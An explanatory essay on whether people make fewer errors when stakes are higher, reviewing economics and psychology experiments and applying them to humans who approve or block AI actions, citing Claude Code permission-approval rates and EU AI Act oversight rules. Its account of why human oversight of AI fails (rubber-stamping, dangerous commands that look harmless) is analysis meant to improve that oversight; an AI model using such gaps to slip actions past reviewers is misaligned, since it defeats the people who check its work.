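# Do people decide better when the stakes are higher, and what that means for overseeing AI

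## The question, and what counts as deciding better

Economists and psychologists have argued for half a century about whether people make fewer mistakes when more depends on the decision. In 1986 the economist Richard Thaler described how other economists often responded to experiments in which people reasoned badly: "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right." Thaler called this an empirical question. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues quote the passage in *Cognitive Biases* (2023) and add that, almost forty years later, careful comparisons between small and very large stakes were still scarce.

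The experiments go back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed in the 1970s that people judge probabilities by rules of thumb that produce predictable errors. Thaler (2016), in *Behavioral Economics*, gives the example of gun deaths in the United States. Most people think homicides outnumber suicides, presumably because homicides come to mind more easily, but suicides are nearly twice as common. Enke and colleagues describe a dispute over the incentives in such experiments. Psychologists often asked these questions without paying anyone for a right answer. Experimental economists objected and paid their subjects, typically a few hours' wages. Economists who do no experiments then objected that this was still very little compared with a mortgage or a pension, and nobody had settled what effect large incentives have.

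Thaler recalls that critics mostly made the point aloud, in workshops, and that the same people tended to add that in real life people get to practise. Thaler accepts that people pay more attention to buying a car than to ordering lunch. But the two replies conflict, because the higher the stakes, the less often a person faces the choice. A household buys milk twice a week and soon learns how much it needs, but it chooses a retirement plan only once or twice.

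Even the claim that people pay more attention when the stakes are higher was in doubt. Zeckhauser (1986), in *Comments*, published in the same journal issue as Thaler's remark, argued that people spread their time too evenly, so that a $100 decision gets relatively too much of it and a $10,000 decision too little. Zeckhauser had found that many Harvard professors had not spent an hour choosing among their retirement plans. Zeckhauser acknowledged that this evidence came from anecdote and introspection, but it is enough to show that the economists' reply was never self-evident.

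The question now matters for artificial intelligence because companies and governments ask people to approve, rate or stop what AI systems do, especially when much depends on the result. Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software for a user, and in its manual mode it asks permission before acting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. It also reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary ones, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was moving most of these approvals to an automated check. It still advises people to review the AI's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on.

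The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems to be "commensurate with the risks", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to halt it, and its makers must help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Two competent people must normally confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system separately before anyone acts on it. The rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

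There are good reasons, including accountability, to want a person at such points regardless of how accurate they are. But how well the person guards against error depends on how good their judgement is when the stakes are highest.

### Whose stakes, and who knows about them

The stakes of a decision are how much better things turn out, for the decider or anyone else, if the decision is right rather than wrong. The incentive is the part of the stakes that affects the decider through pay, blame or reputation.

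In a typical laboratory experiment, only the person deciding gains or loses. A student who answers correctly takes home the bonus, and nobody else is affected. An overseer, meaning a person who judges, approves or corrects what an AI system does, usually has less at stake than the people the decision affects. A programmer who approves a command that wipes a client's database may get a reprimand, while the client may lose their business. If the database were a hundred times more valuable, the client would stand to lose a hundred times as much, but the programmer might get the same reprimand. Results about bonuses therefore apply to overseers only to the extent that harm to others also affects the overseer's own fortunes or conscience.

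Giving people a strong personal stake in their decisions can also make those decisions worse for the people who bear the consequences. Zeckhauser observed that corporate executives often give up substantial expected profit to keep profits rising at a steady rate, although their shareholders hold many stocks and would do better with the higher average. The executives are judged on how their record looks. Similarly, an overseer who expects blame for one approved disaster, but none for a hundred needless refusals, has a reason to refuse too much. One whose manager complains about delays has a reason to approve too much.

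Another difference is what the decider knows about the stakes. People can't take extra care over stakes they haven't noticed. Experimenters who study payment announce the bonus before the task begins, so every subject knows which answers are worth money. In Anthropic's test, the testers could have seen the danger by reading the command, but nothing marked that command as different from the rest. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and none of their own code was at risk. Their poor results are evidence about how people decide when nobody has pointed out the stakes. They are much weaker evidence about an engineer who knows that the next command will run on a live payment system, which is the situation Anthropic's advice about production infrastructure addresses.

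### Error rate and expected loss

The error rate is the share of decisions that are wrong by a standard the decider would accept. Using that standard lets us distinguish correcting a mistake from a change in preferences. Enke and colleagues point to experiments on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. When the sum is large, people play closer to what self-interest predicts. Someone who rejects an insulting share of $10 but accepts the same share of $10,000 may not have made a mistake either time. Useful tests therefore have an answer that subjects would recognise as right once they saw it.

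The expected loss is the error rate multiplied by the loss an error causes. The AI Act defines risk similarly, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). In 1986, Zeckhauser used a similar product to ask how much irrational behaviour matters to an economy, multiplying how often it occurs by how far it moves the result from the rational one.

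Suppose a reviewer gets 5% of decisions wrong and each error costs $100. The expected loss is 0.05 × $100, or $5 per decision. If the cost of an error rises to $10,000 and the reviewer is no more accurate than before, the expected loss rises to $500 per decision. If the reviewer concentrates hard and halves the error rate to 2.5%, the expected loss is $250, still fifty times what it was. To bring it back to $5, the error rate has to fall to 0.05%, from one error in 20 decisions to one in 2,000. In general, if the cost of an error is multiplied by *k*, the error rate must be divided by *k* to keep the expected loss the same.

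This standard is strict, and a decision can be well worth taking without meeting it, because large risks often come with large benefits. But anyone who gives people the most dangerous choices because they expect extra care to make up for the extra danger is assuming that those choices will come close to meeting it.

### Discrimination and threshold

The discussion so far has treated all errors alike. But a reviewer of AI actions can err by letting a bad action through or by blocking a good one, and can easily make fewer errors of one kind by making more of the other. Psychologists use signal detection theory, a standard framework for decisions made on uncertain evidence, to distinguish this trade-off from real improvement.

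The theory assumes that each case gives the decider an impression of some strength, here of how dangerous an action looks. Bad actions look more dangerous on average, but impressions vary, so some good actions look worse than some bad ones. Discrimination is how well the decider tells the two kinds apart, which depends on how far apart their averages are compared with the spread around them. The threshold is how much evidence of danger the decider requires before blocking an action. A reviewer who becomes more cautious lowers this threshold and blocks actions that look only slightly suspicious.

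The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the point with two imaginary people in a memory test for faces. One recognises 84% of the faces shown earlier and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. The other scores 98% and 50%. The same percentages, applied to a reviewer who sees 50 bad actions and 50 good ones, give this result:

| Reviewer | Bad actions blocked (of 50) | Good actions blocked (of 50) | Wrong decisions (of 100) |
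|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 42 | 8 | 16 |
| More cautious | 49 | 25 | 26 |

The cautious reviewer blocks seven more bad actions than the balanced reviewer and seventeen more good ones, but both tell good actions from bad equally well. The usual measure of this ability is *d′*, which equals *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate). The hit rate is the share of bad actions blocked, the false-alarm rate is the share of good actions blocked, and *z* converts a share into a distance in standard deviations on the bell curve. Both reviewers have a *d′* of about 2, so the average bad action looks two standard deviations more dangerous to them than the average good one. The balanced reviewer sets the threshold for blocking halfway between those averages. The cautious reviewer sets it one standard deviation lower, at the average good action, and so blocks half the good actions.

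Caution may still be the right policy. If a missed bad action costs $100 and a blocked good one costs $10 in lost time, the balanced reviewer's errors cost $880 over the 100 cases and the cautious reviewer's cost $350, even though the cautious reviewer is wrong more often. The expected loss is the sum of each kind of error's rate times its cost, so it can fall while the overall error rate rises. In a case like this, a person who responds to higher stakes only by becoming warier is acting sensibly.

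Greater wariness reduces misses, but it also blocks more good actions, and the hundredfold example shows how many. The balanced reviewer misses 16% of bad actions. To cut that to 0.16% without any gain in discrimination, the reviewer would have to lower the threshold until about 83% of good actions were blocked, or about 41 of the 50. Few organisations would accept that. To cut both kinds of error a hundredfold, *d′* would have to rise from 2 to nearly 6, so that good and bad actions looked almost three times as far apart. Trying harder might achieve some of that if the reviewer had been skimming, but not much if the evidence on the screen does not separate the cases.

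Incentives can move a threshold, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, so a study in which better-paid reviewers catch more bad actions doesn't by itself show that they are better at telling bad actions from good ones. The study also needs to count the good actions they blocked. The same entry notes that researchers still mistakenly test people on only one kind of case. Anthropic's figure of 13.6% has the same limitation on its own, because a tester who refused 13.6% of all commands at random would have scored just as well. Users of the product reject about 3% of ordinary permission requests, which suggests that the testers did somewhat better than chance, though the two figures come from different people doing different work.

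### Three claims in one sentence

"People will get it right" combines three claims, and the weaker ones can be true when the stronger ones are false. The weakest is that people try harder when more is at stake: they take longer, look up more information, and check their work. The next is that they make fewer errors, which for an overseer should mean getting better at telling good AI outputs from bad ones, not merely changing how readily they approve them. The strongest is that errors fall fast enough to offset the greater harm each one does, so that the expected loss stays level or at least grows much more slowly than the stakes.

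People often treat evidence for a weaker claim as if it supported a stronger one. Time spent on a decision is easy to measure, but thinking for longer doesn't always lead to a better decision. Enke and colleagues found that students in Nairobi who stood to earn more than a month's income took about 40% longer over their answers and did hardly any better. Expected loss can also rise even when people make fewer errors. When the reviewer halved the error rate but the loss from each error grew a hundredfold, the expected loss was still fifty times higher than before.

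Which claim has to hold depends on how someone wants to use it. An economist who wants to leave a laboratory bias out of a model of house purchases needs the bias to shrink substantially at high stakes. An employer who wants staff to read contracts before signing them may only need them to try harder. People who design methods for keeping AI systems under human control sometimes need the strongest claim, because a single wrong approval could do more harm than all the ordinary mistakes combined.

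## What theories predict about stakes and accuracy

The usual reason for expecting people to decide better when more is at stake is that concentrating takes time and is tiring, so people do less of it when a mistake would matter little. Smith and Walker (1993), in *Monetary Rewards and Decision Cost in Experimental Economics*, modeled this as a person weighing the reward for a better decision against the effort of reaching it. They also surveyed 31 experiments on the effects of rewards. Higher rewards moved the typical choice closer to the rational one in several experiments, and reduced the scatter of choices around the predicted outcome in almost all of them.

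More care can make people's judgments more consistent without making them more accurate. If people guess the weight of a suitcase carelessly, their guesses will vary widely, and more care should bring them closer together. But if the suitcase looks much lighter than it is, careful guesses may cluster around a weight that is too low.

### What extra effort buys

If people weigh effort against what they stand to gain or lose, they should try harder as the stakes rise. How quickly their errors fall depends on how much the extra effort improves their accuracy.

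Suppose a reviewer can spend as long as they like on a decision, and each extra minute halves the chance of error. If the stakes double, it is worth spending exactly one more minute, which keeps the expected loss the same. Now suppose that halving the error rate always requires doubling the total time. If the stakes rise a hundredfold, it is worth spending ten times as long, which cuts the error rate to a tenth, so the expected loss grows tenfold. If the remaining errors come from something that no amount of checking would reveal, a hundredfold rise in the stakes raises the expected loss a hundredfold.

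So the theory firmly predicts only that people will try harder. It would be hard to defend if people who knew the stakes had risen tried no harder, or if they did worse at the same task when a right answer paid more. The Nairobi students' results don't contradict it, because extra thought may have improved their answers very little.

### The flat payoff argument

If people put in less effort when little is at stake, experiments with low stakes may exaggerate how badly they decide when stakes are high. Harrison (1989) made an influential argument of this kind in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*. In a first-price auction, people submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. A higher bid wins more often but leaves less profit. Experimenters had repeatedly found that people bid more than the amount that would maximize their expected profit. Harrison objected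 that the experimenters were measuring how far each bid was from that amount, when the natural measure was how much expected profit the bidder gave up.

The two measures can differ a great deal. Suppose four people bid for an item. Each values it at between $0 and $10, with all amounts equally likely, and three of them follow the theory by bidding three-quarters of their own value. If the fourth values the item at $8, their best bid is $6, which earns $1.02 on average, while a bid of $6.50 earns $0.98. Bidding 50 cents too much costs less than 5 cents on average because winning more often makes up for most of the smaller profit per win. The average payoff therefore changes little near the best bid.

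Harrison (1994), in *Expected Utility Theory and the Experimentalists*, restated the point as a threshold. Choosing well takes some effort, and people may not notice very small differences in reward, so an experiment in which the better choice pays only slightly more is weak evidence that people choose badly. Harrison tested this on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which many people take a sure prize in one case and a gamble in the other, although standard theory says they should take the gamble in both cases or in neither. With imaginary money, 35% of 20 subjects broke this rule. With real money, 15% of another 20 did. In a third group of 20, 5% did when playing for lottery tickets, a form of payment meant to ensure that a wrong choice left them worse off whatever their attitude to risk. The groups are so small that the larger drop amounts to four people, and Harrison acknowledges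 that the smaller one could be chance.

Cox, Smith and Walker (1992), in a comment also titled *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, replied, among other things, that Harrison had reported only median losses. A middling bid seldom wins, so changing it has little effect on expected earnings, and the median doesn't show the large losses from bids that do win. In one series of their experiments, the recommended bids would have earned an average of $48.42 per experiment, but the subjects earned $22.48. Cox, Smith and Walker also objected that utility has no natural unit, so nobody can call a loss of utility "small" without first choosing a scale.

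Their most useful reply was an experiment. If people overbid because it costs them little, they should overbid less when the same mistake costs more. In *Rewards, Experience and Decision Costs in First Price Auctions*, Smith and Walker (1993) multiplied the payoffs by up to 20, so a subject could earn as much as $250. The bids became significantly less scattered but stayed too high. The low cost of mistakes can therefore explain some of the scatter, but not the general tendency to overbid.

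The tendency to bid high may not be a mistake. Cox and colleagues thought people might do it because they dislike risk or enjoy winning, and someone with those preferences may be content with a high bid. So the auctions show that some departures from a simple theory persist when the stakes are higher, but they don't settle whether those departures are errors.

Harrison's argument matters most for decisions with many nearly equal options, such as how many days to spend testing a program. Approving a command that deletes a live database is different, because the wrong choice is far worse than the right one. If people made most laboratory errors because those errors lost them little, there would be reason to expect better decisions about such commands, at least from people who could see the danger.

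### Rational inattention and the logit rule

Rational inattention, a theory that the economist Christopher Sims introduced, describes the effort of thinking more precisely. People start with a rough idea of how good their options are and choose what to find out before deciding. They look into what is most useful to know and ignore what isn't worth the effort. The theory measures how much they learn by how much their uncertainty falls, using entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory.

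Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out how people would choose if they made this trade-off perfectly and each unit of information had the same cost, λ. Such people still make mistakes, because eliminating them would cost too much. When the options look equally promising beforehand, their choices follow the logit rule, which economists already used as a model of noisy choice. For two options, the rule is:

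probability of error = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

Here Δ is the stakes, the difference in value between the better option and the worse one, and β is the decider's precision. In Matějka and McKay's derivation, β is 1/λ, so people choose more precisely when information takes less effort to take in. If β is zero, people choose at random. AI researchers call the same rule Boltzmann rationality and use it to infer people's preferences from their choices, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) explain in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*.

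Suppose someone chooses wrongly 20% of the time when the stakes are 1 unit. The odds of a right choice are then 4 to 1. Under the rule these odds equal exp(βΔ), so β is ln 4, or about 1.39, and each further unit of stakes multiplies the odds by four. The odds are 64 to 1 at 3 units and 4¹⁰ to 1 at 10 units, where the chance of error is about one in a million.

The expected loss is the error rate times the stakes, or Δ / (1 + exp(βΔ)). If we write *x* for βΔ, this equals 1/β times *x* / (1 + *eˣ*). That last fraction starts at zero, rises to a maximum of about 0.28 when *x* is about 1.28, and then falls back towards zero. So the expected loss never exceeds about 0.28/β, however high the stakes. For the person in the example, it peaks at 0.20 when the stakes are just under 1, which is a fairly minor decision, and is almost zero for grave decisions.

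This prediction is even more optimistic than the claim that errors fall fast enough to offset the greater harm. When the stakes rise from 1 to 10, a tenfold fall in the error rate would offset the greater harm, but under the logit rule the rate falls about 200,000-fold.

### Do people respond that strongly?

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed 52 people screens of 100 red and blue balls and asked them to judge whether 49 or 51 were red. Participants had no time limit, so anyone willing to count could get every answer right. A correct answer was worth 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point raised the chance of winning $40. Each person judged 50 screens at each reward level.

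Average accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. If we set β from the lowest reward and treat the group as one decider, the logit rule predicts an error rate of about one in 700,000 at the highest reward, but the actual rate was one in four. Subjects lost an average of 1.65 points per screen to errors at the lowest reward and nearly 24 at the highest, about a 14-fold increase, while the stakes rose 19-fold.

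The results for individuals also show a weak response. They are a useful check on the averages, which can mislead because some subjects were nearly perfect throughout and others did little better than guess. In 221 comparisons between pairs of reward levels for the same person, Dean and Neligh found that accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the model predicts in 66 and significantly faster in only 8. Caplin and Dean, in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, had also found that people's mistakes responded less to incentives than this version of the theory implies.

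The broader idea of rational inattention fit the data much better. Its minimum requirements in the ball task are that people use what they learn sensibly and don't become less accurate when the reward rises. Dean and Neligh found no significant violation of either requirement for 81% of subjects.

Another of Dean and Neligh's experiments shows that people decide how closely to look. They offered 28 people a choice between a safe 50 points and a second option that paid slightly more or somewhat less, depending on the number of red balls on a screen. People had little to gain from counting, and they took the second option only 28% of the time when it was the better one. Dean and Neligh then added a third option that paid either 100 points or nothing, which made it worth finding out how many balls were red. People who did so sometimes discovered that the second option was best. With the third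 option available, people chose the second 56% of the time when it was best. If people had seen the screen with a fixed amount of noise, adding an option could not have made them choose the second one more often.

So people look more carefully when the stakes are higher, but the increase is much smaller than the logit rule with a fixed β predicts. Mookherjee and Sopher (1997) mention experiments with games in which larger payoffs made no significant difference to the outcome, which is also hard to reconcile with a fixed β. If we choose a new β for each level of stakes, the rule no longer predicts how stakes affect accuracy. Economists have also looked for rational inattention outside the laboratory. For example, Bhattacharya and Howard study baseball pitchers in *Rational Inattention in the Infield*.

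### Lapses

The logit rule models deliberate choice, so it leaves out lapses, which are errors whose probability doesn't depend on the stakes, such as slips and moments of inattention. Suppose the person in the earlier example stops paying attention on 2% of decisions, however much is at stake, and then answers at random. Half of those answers are right by luck, so lapses make 1% of all decisions wrong. The total error rate becomes 0.01 + 0.98 / (1 + exp(βΔ)).

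| Stakes | Error rate, logit rule | Expected loss, logit rule | Error rate with lapses | Expected loss with lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 20.6% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.05 | 2.5% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 0.00001 | 1.0% | 0.10 |
| 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 1.0% | 10 |

As the stakes rise, the expected loss still falls at first, because deliberate choices improve quickly. Once lapses account for nearly all the errors, the expected loss grows in proportion to the stakes and no longer has an upper limit.

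It would be very hard to tell the two models apart from ordinary decisions. When the stakes are 1, they give error rates of 20% and 20.6%, and a slightly different β would remove that gap. When the stakes are 10, the error rates differ by a factor of about 10,000. Someone who fits the logit rule to everyday choices and then extends it to a possible disaster is relying on a part of the curve they haven't observed.

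If people sometimes lapse, then at stakes of 100, doubling their precision has no noticeable effect on the expected loss, but halving the lapse rate halves it. Real lapses may become rarer when people know the stakes are high, because they can check twice. But if any part of the error rate doesn't fall as the stakes rise, it will eventually account for most of the remaining errors. An error rate that levels off above zero as the stakes rise would therefore be evidence against the plain logit rule.

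### Differences the decider can't see

In the logit rule, Δ has to be the difference the decider perceives, and the decider may barely notice a large difference in outcome. For example, two database commands can look almost the same even though one deletes a test file and the other deletes every customer record.

In another version of their task, Dean and Neligh paid people $10 for correctly judging whether the number of red balls was above or below a cutoff. People made more mistakes when the number was close to the cutoff, even though the reward was the same. The stakes alone therefore did not determine how accurate they were.

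Suppose two options really differ by 1,000, but the overseer perceives a difference of 1. With the same β as before and no lapses, the overseer chooses wrongly 20% of the time, and the expected loss is 200. The limit of 0.28/β no longer applies, because the error rate depends on the perceived difference, while each error still loses the full 1,000.

If the bad option looks better than the good one, an overseer who believes the stakes are higher will choose the bad option more reliably. The overseer picks it 80% of the time when it seems better by 1, and almost always when it seems better by 10. The bad option can look better when an AI system's mistaken answer is more persuasive than the right one.

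The difference also has to matter to the person deciding, and it may not if most of the harm falls on someone else.

### Effort without the right skill

Whether people can see an important difference often depends on their skill. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies and argued that theories based only on people's dislike of effort leave out skill and other motives for trying hard. Some people already try hard because they enjoy the task or want to look clever, so money adds little. Effort improves a decision only if the person has skills that suit the task. Camerer and Hogarth compare effort to labour and skill to capital, such as the tools on a carpenter's belt.

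An experiment by Libby and Lipe shows that the effect of pay on accuracy can depend on the task. Subjects studied 28 procedures that auditors look for in a company's accounts. Some received a flat fee, and others also earned money for each item they remembered. The second group worked about three minutes longer. They recalled 12.0 procedures unaided, against 9.8 for the first group, but when subjects only had to recognise the procedures on a list, the scores were 16.3 and 15.8. Searching your memory for longer brings back more items, but looking at an item on a list for longer does little to make it more familiar.

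Sometimes people lack the skill a task requires. Samuelson and Bazerman asked people to bid for a company in a problem whose best answer is known to be hard to find. Bidding with real money made the bids more varied but no better.

Extra effort can even lead people to replace a good method with a worse one. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to predict which students had won honours from their grades, and gave them a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. People with no financial incentive mostly used the formula and got 66% right. People who earned 10 cents a trial tended to abandon it for their own judgement and got 63% right. The gap is small, and Camerer and Hogarth warn that many results of this kind need replication. But the mechanism is plausible, and an overseer would make the same mistake if high stakes led them to overrule a system that is usually more accurate than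 they are.

On this account, higher stakes should help where people lack ordinary diligence, and do little where they are already near their best or don't know how to do the task. If untrained people reliably caught up with trained ones once the reward was large enough, the account would be wrong. But almost any result can be explained afterwards by calling the task too easy, too hard or badly matched to people's skills, so a proper test has to measure or supply the skill separately. In one study that Camerer and Hogarth cite, experimenters taught some bargainers to reason backwards from the final round. Those bargainers then behaved differently from the untaught ones, which suggests that the untaught ones hadn't known the method. Smith and Walker estimated that, in auctions, experience from one earlier session brought bids into line with the theory about as well as multiplying the payment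 by ten.

The effect of higher stakes also depends on how far ahead people know about them. A person or organisation that expects to make important decisions may train for them, but useful skills can take years to build. A reviewer who can't read the programming language used in the code won't learn it during the review, however much depends on the answer.

### Too much pressure

Theories of arousal and pressure give more reason than the theories so far to expect a skilled person to do worse simply because the stakes are high. The best known is the Yerkes–Dodson law, usually drawn as an upside-down U in which performance rises to a peak as people become more aroused and then declines. The peak is supposed to come at a lower level of arousal for harder tasks.

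The original evidence is a weak basis for such a general law. In 1908 the psychologists Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to tell a white box from a black one, giving them an electric shock when they chose wrongly. When the boxes were easy to tell apart, stronger shocks made the mice learn faster. When the boxes were harder to tell apart, a medium or weaker shock worked best. Yerkes and Dodson used only a few mice at each shock level. They measured how quickly the mice learned a habit, not how well a trained animal or person performs. They also varied the strength of a punishment without measuring arousal, which is the horizontal axis of the modern curve.

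The curve is also hard to test unless researchers can locate the peak in advance. Otherwise, they can explain any improvement under higher stakes by saying that people were to the left of the peak, and any decline by saying that they were to the right. It would count strongly against the law if people kept improving at hard tasks while independent measures showed their arousal rising to extreme levels.

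Two other accounts are more specific about how pressure harms performance. According to the distraction account, worrying about the result takes up attention that the task needs. This should most harm work that requires holding several things in mind, such as mental arithmetic or tracing how a change in one part of a program affects another. According to the self-monitoring account, people under pressure disrupt what they normally do automatically by watching how they do it. This should mostly harm well-practised skills, such as a basketball player's free throw. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that incentives can harm performance this way, but none of the studies in their main review tested such skills.

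Researchers can tell the two accounts apart by giving people a simple second task, such as listening for a particular sound. The extra task should hurt performance if worry is already using up attention, but it may help if experts are watching themselves too closely, because it gives them something else to attend to. Checking an AI system's work mostly involves reading and reasoning, so distraction by worry is probably the greater danger for overseers. Experienced reviewers who normally judge cases at a glance could still start to second-guess themselves.

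## Laboratory experiments that raise the payment for a right answer

The most direct way to test these theories is to ask people the same questions and pay them different amounts for right answers. Experimenters have done this since the 1950s, but rarely with sums as large as a month's income.

### A month's income for one right answer

Enke and colleagues could afford to offer that much because they ran their experiment in Nairobi, where they recruited 1,236 university students in 2019. Each student answered two questions with no bonus, then learned that they could earn a bonus on the next two, which tested a different kind of reasoning. The experimenters picked one of these two at random and, if the answer was right, paid 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30) in some sessions and 13,000 shillings in others. The median student's income was 12,000 shillings a month. Adjusted for local prices, the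 two bonuses were equivalent to $23.50 and $2,350 in the United States.

The questions all had right answers, and psychologists already knew that most people answer them wrong. In one problem, about breast cancer screening, 1% of women screened at age 40 have the disease. A woman who has it gets a positive mammogram 80% of the time, and a woman who doesn't have it gets one 9.6% of the time. People usually greatly overestimate the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do about 95 of the 990 women without cancer. Only 8 of the 103 women with positive results have cancer, or 7.8%. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect because people overlook how rare the disease is.

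The other three groups of questions were shorter:

- The Cognitive Reflection Test asks questions with a tempting wrong answer. A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.
- The Wason selection task shows four cards and a rule, such as "every card with an even number is green on the back". People have to turn over only the cards that could prove the rule false.
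- The anchoring task gave students an arbitrary number, close to 20 or to 80, and asked whether light takes more or fewer minutes than that to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. They then gave their own estimate, which tended to drift towards the arbitrary number.

Enke and colleagues also wrote easier versions of two tasks. They restated the base-rate problems using counts of people and a diagram, and turned the card problem into one about checking drinkers' ages in a bar.

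| Task | Extra time with the large bonus | Wrong answers, small bonus | Wrong answers, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 35% | 62% | 52% |
| Base rates, as probabilities | 47% | 89% | 92% |
| Base rates, as counts | 52% | 75% | 68% |
| Card task, abstract | 30% | 81% | 86% |
| Card task, in a bar | 28% | 41% | 38% |

The large bonus made students try harder. They took 39% longer on average, or about 72 seconds more per question, whereas the small bonus had made almost no difference. But the only statistically significant improvement was on the Cognitive Reflection Test, where scores rose by about 10 percentage points. The arbitrary numbers in the anchoring task influenced estimates as strongly as before. Even with a month's income at stake, students got roughly 40% to 90% of the answers wrong, depending on the task.

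The experiment was large enough to make some of these null results informative. The data rule out an improvement of more than about 4 points on the abstract versions of the base-rate and card tasks. On the easier versions, a gain as large as the one on the Cognitive Reflection Test remains possible.

Even in the successful case, errors fell far too little to offset the higher stakes. A wrong answer cost students a bonus 100 times larger, while the error rate fell only from 62% to 52%, so the expected loss grew about 84-fold (100 × 0.52 / 0.62). With an error rate of 44%, the most favourable end of the statistical range, it would still have grown about 71-fold. To keep the expected loss level, students would have had to make fewer than one error in 160 answers.

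### Why the extra time helped so little

The students probably believed the offer and remembered it, since they worked longer for the large bonus. Two-thirds recalled its exact size afterwards, and the results look much the same when Enke and colleagues count only those students' answers.

A better explanation is that effort helps only people who have the right skill. Anyone who doubts that the ball costs 10 shillings can check by addition, because the bat would then cost 110 and the two together 120 instead of 110. But a student who thinks an 80% detection rate means an 80% chance of cancer can go over the problem several times and find nothing wrong. Enke and colleagues conclude that such problems mainly require "the right way of looking at the problem". Among students with the same bonus, each extra minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more right answers.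 This is a correlation, and slow students may have been slow because they were stuck, but it is consistent with the explanation.

The students also rated their confidence at 6.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 7, for both the Cognitive Reflection Test and the card tasks. The larger bonus hardly changed these ratings. The students may have realised that their extra work hadn't helped, or they may have been so sure of their first answer that they saw little reason to work harder still. If they were that sure, raising the stakes further wouldn't help much, because people who feel certain don't look for their mistake or ask anyone else to.

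Paying people to predict their own performance accurately doesn't reliably make their predictions more realistic. Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf (2025), in *Reducing cheap talk?*, had people study lists of words and predict whether they would remember each one. Some participants could earn up to 5 cents for each accurate prediction. These participants became more optimistic about nearly all the words but remembered no more of them, so they were markedly overconfident. They got slightly better at telling which words they would remember in only one of the two experiments.

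The Nairobi experiment has limits as a guide to important decisions. Enke and colleagues chose their puzzles because people were known to get them wrong, so the error rates don't show how often people err at work. The students answered alone and in one sitting, with no chance to practise or learn from feedback. Someone with a month's pay at stake could normally sleep on the decision, look up the method or ask a colleague. The choice of students is less of a concern, because their unpaid scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test were close to the average for some 45,000 people, mostly in America and Europe, who had answered the same questions in other studies.

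These limits matter a great deal for an overseer who can stop the process and get help, but less for one who has to approve or refuse something within minutes using only their own judgement.

### What many smaller studies found

Some reviews of the wider literature are more encouraging than the Nairobi experiment. Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 studies and found that higher pay most often left average performance unchanged, although it usually made people's answers less scattered. Higher pay did improve performance in a good number of studies, typically on judgement tasks where trying harder helps. But they knew of no replicated study in which raising incentives alone eliminated violations of rationality.

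A review of 131 experiments by Bonner and colleagues, which Bröder and colleagues summarise, helps to explain the mixed results. Incentives were more likely to help with memory, clerical work and vigilance (watching for something to appear) than with judgement and choice. Overseers do both kinds of work. Spotting a forbidden file name in a long list is mostly vigilance, and pay might well improve it. Pay is less likely to help with judgements such as whether an unfamiliar plan is safe.

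But counting how many studies found an effect can mislead if most of them were too small to detect it. Yechiam (2024), in *Behavioral economics enhancers*, therefore looks mainly at meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. They usually state effects in standard deviations, written *d*. A *d* of 0.2 means that the average person with an incentive does better by a fifth of the typical spread between people. Yechiam calculates that only 17% of studies with 100 participants would find an effect of that size statistically significant. A small real benefit would therefore produce inconsistent results like those in the existing literature.

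*Revisiting the effect of incentivization on cognitive reflection* (Yechiam and Zeif, 2023) pooled studies that directly compared people with and without payment on the Cognitive Reflection Test, 2,836 people in all, and found an effect of 0.21. This is close to the improvement of about 0.20 standard deviations on the same test in Nairobi. Yechiam and Zeif stress that the benefit is real, while Enke and colleagues stress how many errors remain, so the two results conflict less than they first appear to.

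Pooled results for the conjunction fallacy are similar. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman concerned with social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Across 11 studies, Yechiam reports an effect of 0.19. On average, 45% of people answered correctly without payment and 55% with it. This improvement is worthwhile, but it removes less than a fifth of the errors.

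The size of the payment had no detectable effect on the conjunction fallacy. If a small payment helps as much as a larger one, people may simply be taking the question more seriously once any money depends on it. In that case, very high stakes might not help much more than ordinary ones. The evidence is mixed, though. In a larger set of studies of the Cognitive Reflection Test, Yechiam and Zeif found that bigger payments were associated with better scores, and in Nairobi the large bonus had a clear effect while the small one did not.

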